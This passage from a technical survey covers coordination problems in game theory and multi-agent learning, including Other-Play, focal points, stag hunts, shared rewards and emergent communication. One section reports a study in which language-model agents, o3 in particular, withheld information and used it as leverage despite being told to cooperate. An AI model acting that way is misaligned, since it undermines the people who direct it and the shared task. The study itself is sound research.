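Random relabelling does not help here because each agent keeps the same labels for the whole episode. Whatever the labels are, an agent can still tell the lever just pulled from the other one. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, different training runs produced incompatible policies.

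We can analyse the problem exactly as a label-free coordination game, in which the players are designers and their strategies are learning algorithms. Each designer receives a copy of the original game with randomly assigned labels and trains a joint policy on it. In one copy, for example, the second agent's levers might have swapped numbers, so the agents earn 1 by pulling levers with *different* numbers. We then translate the policies back into the original labels and form a team with one agent from each designer. Every designer's payoff is the team's expected return. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that earns the most when every designer uses it.

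Treutlein and colleagues solve this problem by adding a tie-breaking rule to Other-Play. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scoring function must always produce a single winner and must choose equivalent policies regardless of the labels. In the two-round game, it could favour repeating, because the agents' actions are more closely correlated under that policy.

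In their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues used a more general scoring function. It first removes the labels from the record of an episode by writing 0 for the first action that appears, 1 for the next new one, and so on. A neural network with random but fixed weights then turns the record into a number, and a policy's score is the average of these numbers over many episodes. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible return in both of the small games tested. They also prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem.

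However, Treutlein and colleagues do not consider this a satisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because all the designers must use the same random network, and zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude such arbitrary arrangements. A central authority could recommend a tie-breaking rule, or designers might share a natural preference for simple policies such as repeating a successful choice. But in some games, none of the solutions the rule could select is sensible. In their other test game, the agents have slightly different tasks, so Other-Play can use that difference to decide which agent should switch levers after a mismatch. They think this choice is arbitrary and that both agents should guess again, but that would earn less, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem does it.

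They instead propose letting designers share general ideas about how to train agents, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, and finding them automatically can take too much computation in a large game. Muglich and colleagues therefore look for "expected return symmetries", which are relabellings that preserve how well good policies perform, even if they do not preserve the game itself.

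More exactly, an expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every policy in a certain set of optimal self-play policies into another policy in that set. Every policy in the set tries each action with nonzero probability, and tries actions with higher estimated values more often. Without this condition, a relabelling could be harmful in situations that optimal agents never reach, and their return would be unchanged.

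Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, but some expected return symmetries are not ordinary ones. In one of Muglich and colleagues' examples, two agents earn 1 immediately if both choose action 0. If both choose action 1, they earn the same total in a different way. Swapping the actions changes what happens in the game, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. But it turns one optimal convention into the other, and separate training runs could produce different conventions.

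Each designer trains several self-play policies and then freezes them. A second round of training searches for relabellings under which those policies still earn a high return. In Hanabi, for instance, the program swaps two actions and trains a neural network to find a matching change in the observations. The designer keeps the relabellings that best preserve the return and uses them in Other-Play.

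In Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25, agents that used 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 when paired with agents from other runs, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 reorderings of the card colours. Both groups scored nearly 24 with their training partners, so the learned relabellings improved coordination across runs with almost no loss in self-play.

The result in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, is much weaker. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents did much worse with their own partners.

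Expected return symmetries do not solve the two-round game with two levers either. Muglich and colleagues consider only relabellings of actions and observations, and none of these turns "repeat" into "switch". With a third lever, the agents can guarantee a match in the second round. After a match, repeating is the only sure way to match again, since there are now two other levers to switch to. After a mismatch, both agents can pull the one lever that neither has tried. If a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch earns 0, the expected total is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

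### Focal points

People often coordinate by using the information that Other-Play excludes. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York should go to meet. They had many places to choose from and no way to confer. Schelling argued that people solve such problems by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out so much that each expects the other to choose it. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, summarises the advice as looking for an option with a unique feature that all the players are likely to notice.

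Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this with questions such as "Name any flower." One group could answer however they liked. Each person in the other group was asked to try to give the same answer as a randomly assigned, anonymous partner in the same room. The table uses the results that Geurts reports. Each match rate is the sum of the squared shares of the common answers, which slightly underestimates the true rate because it leaves out rarer answers.

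| Question | Top answer, free choice | Top answer, trying to match | Match rate, free choice | Match rate, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% | 2% | 39% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% | 3% | 21% |

Trying to match changed people's answers. Only 4.5% of those who answered freely chose the number 1, but it was the most common answer among those who needed to match. This fits Schelling's account, since 1 is unique as the first positive whole number. But on every question in the table, most pairs would still have failed to match.

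Geurts also describes the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection that standing out is not in itself a reason to choose an option. Each player should choose it only if they expect the other to, so neither has an initial reason to choose it. Geurts replies that people do not reason with unlimited rigour, and that it is rational to take this into account. Evidence about what people choose also provides an initial reason. Someone who had seen the table would have good grounds to answer "1990".

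People do not reliably choose the odd option when it is worth less than the others. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues with a close equivalent of the lever game. Two players could match on any of four options worth 10 to each, or on a fifth worth 9. The options had labels, but no label stood out. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the option worth 9. In Nottingham, players chose each of the five about equally often, which gives an expected reward of 1.96.

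The participants also played games in which every option had the same value, and the labels in those games differed between the cities. In Amsterdam, the odd one out tended to be the focal point, so players may have looked for the odd option in the lever-like game too. Faillo and colleagues' own experiments support the idea that people are less likely to look for the best joint solution when each alternative pays more on its own.

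### When labels help

A label helps by making one of several equal options unique. Suppose all ten levers pay 1, but one is red and the others are grey. If both agents can see the colours, exchanging the red lever with a grey one is no longer a symmetry. The red lever becomes the odd option with u = 1, so Other-Play would choose it. Faillo and colleagues note that several theories of focal points similarly treat the labelled game as one in which the focal option is better than the rest.

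A shared reward helps people use labels to coordinate. Faillo and colleagues report that in one set of experiments, people coordinated well on a clearly labelled option when their interests matched, but no better than chance when their interests conflicted even slightly. In a later set, labels still helped despite a conflict, though less.

But both parties must read the labels the same way, because labels they read differently can be worse than no labels. Suppose two manufacturers number the same ten levers from opposite ends, and each programs its agent to pull lever 1. The agents pull levers at opposite ends and always earn 0, whereas choosing at random would earn them 0.1 on average.

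The parties must also know that they are both trying to match. Someone from Mehta and colleagues' matching group and someone answering freely would name the same year only about 5% of the time, compared with 39% for two people trying to match.

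## When effort is wasted unless others match it: the minimum-effort game and the stag hunt

In the lever game, agents fail to match because several options are equally good. The minimum-effort game has a single best outcome that every player can identify, but groups often miss it. Each player's effort is deducted from their own payoff, and it is wasted unless everyone else matches it.

### The minimum-effort game

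Each player chooses an effort level without knowing what the others will choose. Player i then receives

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (player i's own effort) + c

where a is greater than b, and b is zero or more. The group produces only as much as its least active member allows, but players pay for all the effort they supply.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran this game with groups of students. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7, with a = $0.20, b = $0.10 and c = $0.60, as Crawford (1991) describes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. The table gives some of the payoffs in dollars.

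| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Adding a unit of effort costs a player $0.10 without raising the minimum, and dropping a unit saves $0.10 but lowers the minimum, which loses the player $0.20. The game therefore has seven equilibria of this kind, which pay each player from $0.70 to $1.30.

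The students could not communicate, and after each round they learned only their group's minimum. Each group of 14 to 16 played first with the payoffs above. In some sessions, the group then played with b = 0 and afterwards with the original payoffs again. Some of the students later played in pairs.

| Setting | What the students chose |
|---|---|
| 14–16 players, b = 0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
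| Same players, b = 0 | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% by round 5 |
| Same players, b = 0.10 again | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs, b = 0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| New pairs each round, b = 0.10 | No clear trend |

Crawford concludes that the students understood their incentives and chose lower effort because they were uncertain about the other players. The same people chose the highest effort when it was free and abandoned it when the cost returned. The results for fixed pairs also show that cost alone did not prevent coordination. In a related experiment, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice could not lower everyone's payoff. Groups of nine almost always settled at their first-round median.

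With b = 0, every player receives the same payoff, $0.20 times the minimum effort plus $0.60. But setting b to zero also makes effort free. Choosing 7 then never earns a player less than choosing a lower effort, so players don't need any confidence in the others. To isolate the effect of sharing a reward, we have to keep the cost of effort and pool the payoffs.

### How much confidence a shared reward saves

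Take 15 players with a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, and suppose one of them considers supplying one more unit of effort. The unit costs 0.10. It raises the minimum, and so earns 0.20, only if the other 14 all supply it too. If the probability of that is p, the unit pays when

0.20p − 0.10 > 0, or p > 1/2

If the player expects each of the 14 others to supply the unit independently with probability q, then q¹⁴ must exceed 1/2, so q must be at least about 0.95.

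Now suppose we add up all 15 payoffs and give every player the total as a shared reward. When the others match it, the extra unit adds 15 × 0.20 = 3.00 to the total, and it still costs 0.10. It pays when

3.00p − 0.10 > 0, or p > 1/30

The required probability for each of the other players falls to about 0.78. Sharing the reward lowers the confidence each player needs in the others but does not remove the need for it. The reduction shrinks as the group grows.

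| Players | Required probability for each other player, own payoff | Required probability for each other player, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

All seven equilibria survive in the shared-reward version. If everyone else chooses 1, an agent that chooses 2 lowers the shared reward by 0.10.

An agent that expects the other 14 to choose among the seven levels at random would still do badly. The probability that they all choose at least 2 is about 0.12, and that they all choose at least 3 is about 0.009. An agent that receives only its own payoff should therefore choose 1, and an agent with the shared reward should choose 2. Learners are in a similar position during early exploration, as in the penalty game.

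Sharing the reward does remove one source of instability, because no player can earn more than the others. Suppose players are paid separately and everyone chooses 7, then one player drops to 6. That player's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's falls to $1.10, so the player who dropped is now the best paid. Crawford points out that in evolutionary models, where the best-paid behaviour spreads, the lower choice can take over even though it makes everyone worse off.

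Experiments with people also suggest that beliefs matter more than goodwill. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that groups whose members felt closer to one another were more likely to reach the better outcomes in such games, and they identify beliefs, rather than concern for the others' payoffs, as a primary reason.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

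The stag hunt is a simpler game with the same problem. Crawford traces both games to an example that Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all do their part. In the two-player version, each player chooses to hunt the stag or to forage alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
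| Forage | 1, r | 1, 1 |

Here r is the payoff for hunting alone, which is negative because the stag injures a lone hunter. The players' interests are aligned, since both like hunting together best. But if one player hunts alone, that player gets r and the other gets 1. Because their payoffs can differ, the stag hunt is not a common-payoff game.

Both (Hunt, Hunt) and (Forage, Forage) are equilibria. Hunting together is payoff-dominant, which means that no player would do better in another equilibrium and at least one would do worse.

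Risk dominance concerns how much confidence each equilibrium requires. If a player thinks the partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is better when

2p + r(1 − p) > 1, or p > (1 − r)/(2 − r)

With r = −6, the player must be more than 7/8 sure that the partner will hunt before hunting is the better choice. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Foraging is risk-dominant here because a 50% chance that the partner hunts is too low to make hunting better.

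Global games, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, give a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. Suppose the payoff from foraging is s instead of 1, and each player observes s with a small private error. Whatever the partner does, foraging is better if s is above 2 and hunting is better if s is below −6. In between, each player forages when the observed value is above some cutoff. A player who observes exactly the cutoff thinks the partner is equally likely to have observed a higher or a lower value, and so expects the partner to hunt with probability 1/2. The expected payoff from hunting is then (2 − 6)/2 = −2, so the cutoff is −2. When s is 1, both players forage, although they would both prefer to hunt together.

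A shared reward changes this prediction. If both players receive the sum of their payoffs, a mismatch gives the same total whichever of them hunts. A player whose partner is equally likely to hunt or forage therefore hunts whenever hunting together gives a higher total than foraging together. This raises the cutoff from −2 to 2.

The same reasoning applies to 15 players choosing between two neighbouring effort levels. A player at the cutoff considers the number of others choosing the higher level equally likely to be anything from 0 to 14, so the probability that all 14 choose it is 1/15. This is too low for a player who receives only their own payoff, because they need a probability of 1/2 to choose the higher level, but a player with the shared reward needs only 1/30. This is a strong theoretical argument for sharing rewards, but it assumes that players reason carefully about what the others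 have observed, and agents that learn by trial and error may not.

### Learners that value a partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested whether learning agents hunt more often if they also value their partner's reward. Each agent i maximises

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, while one with α = 0.5 gives its own reward and the other agent's equal weight. If both agents use α = 0.5, they have the same objective, so the stag hunt becomes a common-payoff game.

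In the stag hunt with r = −6, an agent should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability above 7(1 − α)/8. This threshold is 7/8 for a selfish agent and 7/16 for one with α = 0.5. It reaches zero only when α is 1, meaning the agent gives its own reward no weight. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove for stag hunts in general that as either agent's α rises, the pair ends up hunting from a wider range of starting beliefs.

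Making one agent prosocial can therefore be enough to get both to hunt, which helps a developer who controls only one of them. If the prosocial agent starts to hunt, its selfish partner can learn that hunting brings more reward. In simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither arrangement guaranteed that the pair would hunt. Even a developer who cares only about their own agent's reward may do better by making it prosocial.

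The same pattern appeared in several simple video games, but it depended on how easily the agents could discover the better joint behaviour. In one game, plants were worth more if both agents let them mature. An agent exploring at random often came across mature plants, so its partner soon benefited from waiting, and making one agent prosocial helped. In another, the stag moved towards the nearest agent, which usually touched it alone and suffered the penalty. Even a prosocial agent therefore learned to avoid the stag, and making only one agent prosocial gave little benefit.

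Larger groups were harder to influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested five agents in a version of the minimum-effort game. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. The agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

This is weaker evidence about shared rewards than it first appears, because each agent's own reward was combined with the group's average. With equal weights and A = 2, an extra unit of effort raises an agent's expected reward only if the probability that the other four all match it is above 0.3. That threshold is 0.5 for selfish agents and 0.1 with a fully shared reward, so unmatched effort still reduced an agent's reward more than it would have if the reward were fully shared.

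Prosocial rewards also have drawbacks. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games where interests conflict, and that rewards that depend on other agents vary more, which can slow learning. If the partner can't adapt, the agent does better by being selfish.

### Disputes over which equilibrium to choose

In the stag hunt, both players agree on which equilibrium is best. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players disagree about which equilibrium is best. One example is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

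| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players choose Bach, the total payoff is higher, and if both choose Stravinsky, their payoffs are equal. A mixed-motive coordination problem is a game with several equilibria, each best by some reasonable standard such as total payoff or fairness, where the players get a poor result if they follow different standards.

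Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play this game repeatedly. In one method, an agent first learns a policy that is best by a chosen standard, then punishes a partner who departs from it. Two agents trained to maximise their combined payoff earned about 3.9 and 1.0 per round, even when they came from separate training runs. Two agents trained to avoid unequal payoffs earned 2 each. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, both earned 0.

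Agents trained with another method, in which each agent accounts for how its partner learns, averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners but 1.30 and 0.70 with agents from other runs. All these agents were trained with the same algorithm, so a shared method was not enough for agents from different runs to coordinate as well as training partners did.

If both agents instead received the sum of their payoffs, each would get 5 when both choose Bach and 4 when both choose Stravinsky, so they would have no reason to disagree about which is better. In the button game, agents that get a chance to adapt can settle on either button without loss. But Stastny and colleagues point out that in a mixed-motive game, an agent willing to accept any efficient outcome can be exploited by one that insists on its favourite.

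A shared reward therefore removes disputes over which equilibrium to choose, but someone must first persuade the players to share their rewards. In this game, the second player would have to accept a personal payoff of 1 instead of 2.

### Gifts and reward shaping

Gifting leaves agents selfish but lets them give rewards to each other. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let agents in the stag hunt give their partner 10 points in addition to taking their ordinary action. The giver loses what the partner gains, so the total reward stays the same.

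In a game played once, giving lowers the giver's reward by 10 points whatever the partner does, so no equilibrium in which players choose fixed actions includes a gift. Wang and colleagues prove that gifting neither adds nor removes such equilibria. But gifting can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because learners try gifts before they discover that giving lowers their own reward. A gift of 10 points turns a lone hunter's −6 into 4, which reduces the loss from early attempts at hunting.

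The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with the agents hunting together.

| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, r = −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Two players, r = −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two players, r = −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, r = −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, r = −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifting helped most when hunting alone carried a large penalty, but about four in five two-player runs still failed. With r = −2, gifting slightly reduced success, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. In repeated games, gifts can create new equilibria in which one player's behaviour depends on receiving them. Gifting can't help agents that already share the total reward, since a gift leaves the total unchanged.

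Potential-based reward shaping gives agents additional rewards for reaching promising situations. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising it is. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In a grid version of the stag hunt, for example, the potential could be higher when both agents are close to the stag. Over an episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. The agents' behaviour cannot change this amount, so the shaping leaves every equilibrium in place. It can still guide exploration and so affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a stag hunt that ends after a single choice, it adds the same amount to every outcome and makes no difference.

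A direct bonus for hunting, by contrast, changes the game itself. If hunting earned 8 extra points, a lone hunter would receive 2 instead of −6, and hunting would be the better choice whatever the partner did. To add such a bonus, the designer would need to know beforehand that hunting is the right behaviour.

### Language models that can help at no cost

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied a setting in which agents neither lost nor earned anything by helping each other. Ten copies of the same language model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could request pieces, send copies of its own, and submit finished tasks. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

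The agents had this cooperative instruction but no shared payoff, since each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted. If the agents had shared the total revenue, sending a requested piece could have raised the sender's payoff but not lowered it.

The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one test, the system requested every missing piece, so the agents had to decide whether to send them. In the other, the system answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sending and submitting, and the table gives each model's output as a percentage of that. The last column shows the effect of paying the sender $1,000 per piece, a tenth of the value of a task.

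| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Sending automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

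Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once it no longer had to make requests, so competence was its main problem. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite pattern, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to withholding. Consistent with this, about 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output.

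The test separates the two causes less cleanly for o3-mini. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached half of the maximum output. When the system made all the requests, which should have made the task easier, its output fell to 17% of the maximum. The share of completed tasks that it submitted also fell, from 95% to 61%. Almost none of its notes mentioned withholding, and it may have struggled with the larger number of messages.

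Clearer instructions also raised output without any change in payoffs. Instructions to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks immediately doubled the output of GPT-5 mini agents to 77% of the maximum, more than they reached with the bonus. The same instructions raised o3's output only to 31%, less than it reached with the bonus.

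## Lost messages and unshared codes: the electronic mail game and learned signalling

In the stag hunt, players forage because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt. A message could give them that confidence, but only if it arrives, the receiver believes it, and both players interpret it the same way.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced the electronic mail game in 1989. Two players each choose A or B, and the best choice depends on whether the world is in state a or b. State b has probability p < 1/2. The table lists player 1's payoff first, with L > M > 0.

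| Player 1, player 2 | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | M, M | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, −L | 0, −L |
| B, A | −L, 0 | −L, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | M, M |

The players do best if both choose A in state a and both choose B in state b. In either state, a player who chooses B alone loses L, while a player who chooses A never loses anything.

Only player 1 sees the state. In state b, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's computer, and each computer then automatically acknowledges every message it receives. Each message has a small probability e of failing to arrive, and the exchange ends at the first failure. In state a, the computers send nothing. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action. With e = 0.01, the two computers send a total of 100 messages on average in state b.

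A player whose last message got no reply cannot tell whether the message failed to arrive or its acknowledgement did. The message itself fails with probability e. The message arrives and the acknowledgement fails with probability (1 − e)e. Given that no reply came, the probability that the message itself failed is

e / [e + (1 − e)e] = 1/(2 − e)

This is always slightly more than a half. With e = 0.01, it is 0.5025.

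In state b, a player who thinks the partner will choose B with probability q expects qM − (1 − q)L from B and 0 from A. B is therefore better only if q is above L/(L + M), which is more than a half because L is greater than M. Rubinstein's argument then goes step by step:

1. In state a, player 1 chooses A, which never pays less than B in that state.
2. If player 2's computer has received nothing, either the state is a or the first message failed. State a is more likely, and player 1 chooses A there, so player 2 chooses A.
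3. If player 1's computer has sent one message and had no reply, player 2 has probably received nothing and will choose A. The probability that player 2 chooses B is below a half, so player 1 chooses A.
4. If player 2's computer has sent one acknowledgement and had no reply, the acknowledgement probably failed. Player 1's computer has then sent only one message, and player 1 will choose A, so player 2 does too.

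The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages, so both players choose A even after a thousand. In state b, they earn 0 instead of M.

### Common knowledge and limited reasoning

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When the first email arrives, both players know that the state is b. When the acknowledgement arrives, player 1 also knows that player 2 knows. Each further message adds one more level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages makes the state common knowledge. A public announcement to both players would, and choosing B together in state b would then be an equilibrium.

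Coordination does not always need common knowledge, though. Suppose player 1's computer sends a single message and nobody acknowledges it. Player 1 then assigns probability 1 − e to its arrival. If player 2 chooses B on receiving it, player 1's expected payoff from B is (1 − e)M − eL, which is positive when e is small. Acknowledgements undermine this coordination, because if no reply arrives, the probability that the message was lost rises from e to more than a half.

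*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes another way to avoid the coordination failure, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on B if the rate of message failure is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. But small changes to the setup do not always help. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet in public but never all together.

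Rubinstein doubted that people would behave as his argument predicts. One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. A naive player chooses B whenever they know that the state is b. A player with a naive partner only needs to be confident that the partner knows the state, which takes very few messages. A player whose partner reasons this way needs slightly more, and each further step of reasoning adds about one message. Players who reason ten steps ahead would therefore choose B after about a dozen messages, and with e = 0.01 the first dozen all arrive in almost nine exchanges out of ten. On this account, players can coordinate only if they share more levels of knowledge about the state than about each other's reasoning.

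### The same game with a shared payoff

If both players instead receive the same payoff, each gets M when they match on the right action, gets nothing when they match on the wrong one, and loses L when their actions differ. Choosing A is no longer safe, because a player who chooses A also loses L if the partner chooses B.

Suppose player 1 chooses B whenever the state is b, and player 2 chooses B after receiving at least one message. To check that this is an equilibrium, consider player 1 after one message without a reply. Player 2 has received it with probability (1 − e)/(2 − e). The expected payoffs are

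B: [M(1 − e) − L] / (2 − e)

A: −L(1 − e) / (2 − e)

and B is better when

M(1 − e) > Le

In the other cases, player 2 should choose B after receiving a message, because player 1 is then certain to choose B, and A after receiving nothing, because the state is then more likely to be a. The joint policy is therefore an equilibrium whenever the condition holds, which for M = 10 and L = 20 means any e below 1/3.

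With these numbers, player 1 needs to be more than 2/3 sure that player 2 will choose B when payoffs are separate, but only 40% sure when they are shared. At e = 0.01, player 1 is 49.7% sure.

Sharing the payoff also reverses Rubinstein's induction. Suppose the players plan to choose B only after their computers have sent ten messages each. At nine messages, player 2 thinks there is almost an even chance that player 1's computer has sent ten, and with a shared payoff that is enough to make B worthwhile. Player 1 then does better by choosing B at nine too. The threshold keeps falling in this way until player 1 chooses B after sending the first message and player 2 chooses B after receiving it.

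But never choosing B is also an equilibrium, because both players lose L if only one chooses B. If p = 0.4 and e = 0.01, players who act on the first message earn 9.88 on average, while players who never choose B earn 6. If we pair one agent of each kind, they earn about −2, whichever agent is player 1. So Rubinstein's impossibility result doesn't hold when the payoff is shared, but the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium. Independent learners that begin by acting at random should usually find the better equilibrium, because B earns M/2 more than A in state b when the other player acts at random.

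### Messages before play

Even a message that always arrives may not persuade its recipient. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let people make free, non-binding announcements of their choices before they played. In one game, a safe action earned 800 points whatever the partner did, and a risky action earned 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing otherwise.

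Without messages, pairs almost never coordinated on the risky action. They did so about half the time when one player could send a message, and about nine times in ten when both could. Two-way messages let each player hear the other's plan, whereas a one-way sender is left unsure whether the receiver believes the message. In other games in the same study, which added a cooperative option that was not an equilibrium, two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures and were not always more reliable than one-way messages.

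Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such announcements may carry no information. In his example, two players earn 9 each if both take the risky action and 7 each if both take the safe one. If they choose differently, the player who chose the safe action earns 8 and the other earns 0. A player who intends to take the safe action still wants the partner to take the risky one, because that raises their own payoff from 7 to 8. Players would announce the risky action whatever they planned to do, so the partner learns nothing from hearing it.

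This objection does not fully apply to Cooper and colleagues' game with 800 points. A player who intended to play safe earned 800 whatever the partner did, and so gained nothing by misleading them. The experiment shows that free messages can help people coordinate, but it is therefore not a strict test of Aumann's argument.

A shared payoff removes Aumann's objection. If each player received the total of both payoffs, each would get 18 when both take the risk, 14 when both play safe and 8 when they differ. A player who intended to play safe would want the partner to play safe too, and would lose by announcing the risky action.

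### Lewis's signalling game

The people in these experiments understood each other's words, but agents that learn to communicate from scratch have to give their signals a meaning. The philosopher David Lewis described a simple version of this problem in 1969. One of n equally likely states occurs, and only the sender sees it. The sender picks one of n signals, and the receiver sees the signal and picks one of n actions. Each state has one correct action, and both players earn 1 if the receiver picks it.

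In a perfect code, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the correct action. The sender can give the first state any of the n signals, the next state any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. There are therefore n! perfect codes, or 120 for five states and more than 3.6 million for ten.

Suppose we take the sender from one perfect code and the receiver from another, both chosen independently at random. Whatever the state, the receiver links the sender's signal to that state with probability 1/n, so the pair succeeds 1/n of the time on average. This is better than the 1/n! probability that the two codes are identical, because different codes can agree about some states. But a receiver who ignored the signals and guessed at random would also be right 1/n of the time. If some states are more common than others, random codes do worse than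 always guessing the most common state.

Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly affect the payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the term "babbling equilibrium" for the case where agents ignore the channel. This equilibrium can exist even when the agents share a reward, because the receiver has no reason to pay attention to signals that are unrelated to the state, and the sender has no reason to make signals informative if the receiver ignores them.

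Learners can also settle on a code that is only partly informative, called partial pooling. With three states, the sender might use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver then guesses between the first two actions on signal 1 and takes the third action on signals 2 and 3. The pair succeeds 2/3 of the time. If the sender switched to signal 2 for state 2, the receiver would take the wrong action every time in that state, instead of half the time. The receiver cannot improve alone either, because the sender uses signal 2 only for state 3. As in the climbing game, both agents would have to change at once to do better.

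### Do the messages change anything?

A high reward does not prove that agents are communicating, because they can do well in many tasks without messages. Researchers have often looked for a correlation between an agent's messages and what it sees or does. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) gives the usual terms. Positive signalling means that messages correlate with the sender's observations or intended actions, and positive listening means that the receiver changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to a message.

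Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that agents can have positive signalling without positive listening. An agent's messages may match its own actions perfectly while its partner ignores the messages. To detect this, they recommend changing the message and measuring the effect on the other agent's next action, which they call the causal influence of communication. If the receiver's action probabilities stay the same whatever message it gets, it isn't listening. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

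The test does not show whether the receiver understands the message correctly. In Lewis's game, a receiver trained on a different code responds to every signal, but usually with the wrong action. To find such failures, we also need to pair agents from separate training runs.

### Learned codes between separate training runs

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained a simulated drone and a ground vehicle together in 25 separate runs. The drone could see which of four sectors contained the goal, and the vehicle had to drive there. At each decision the drone could send one of four symbols. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98% of the time, but success averaged 14.4% across all 600 combinations of agents from different runs. A hand-written controller that used no messages succeeded about 24% of the time, so messages from a partner trained in a different run were,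 on average, worse than no messages.

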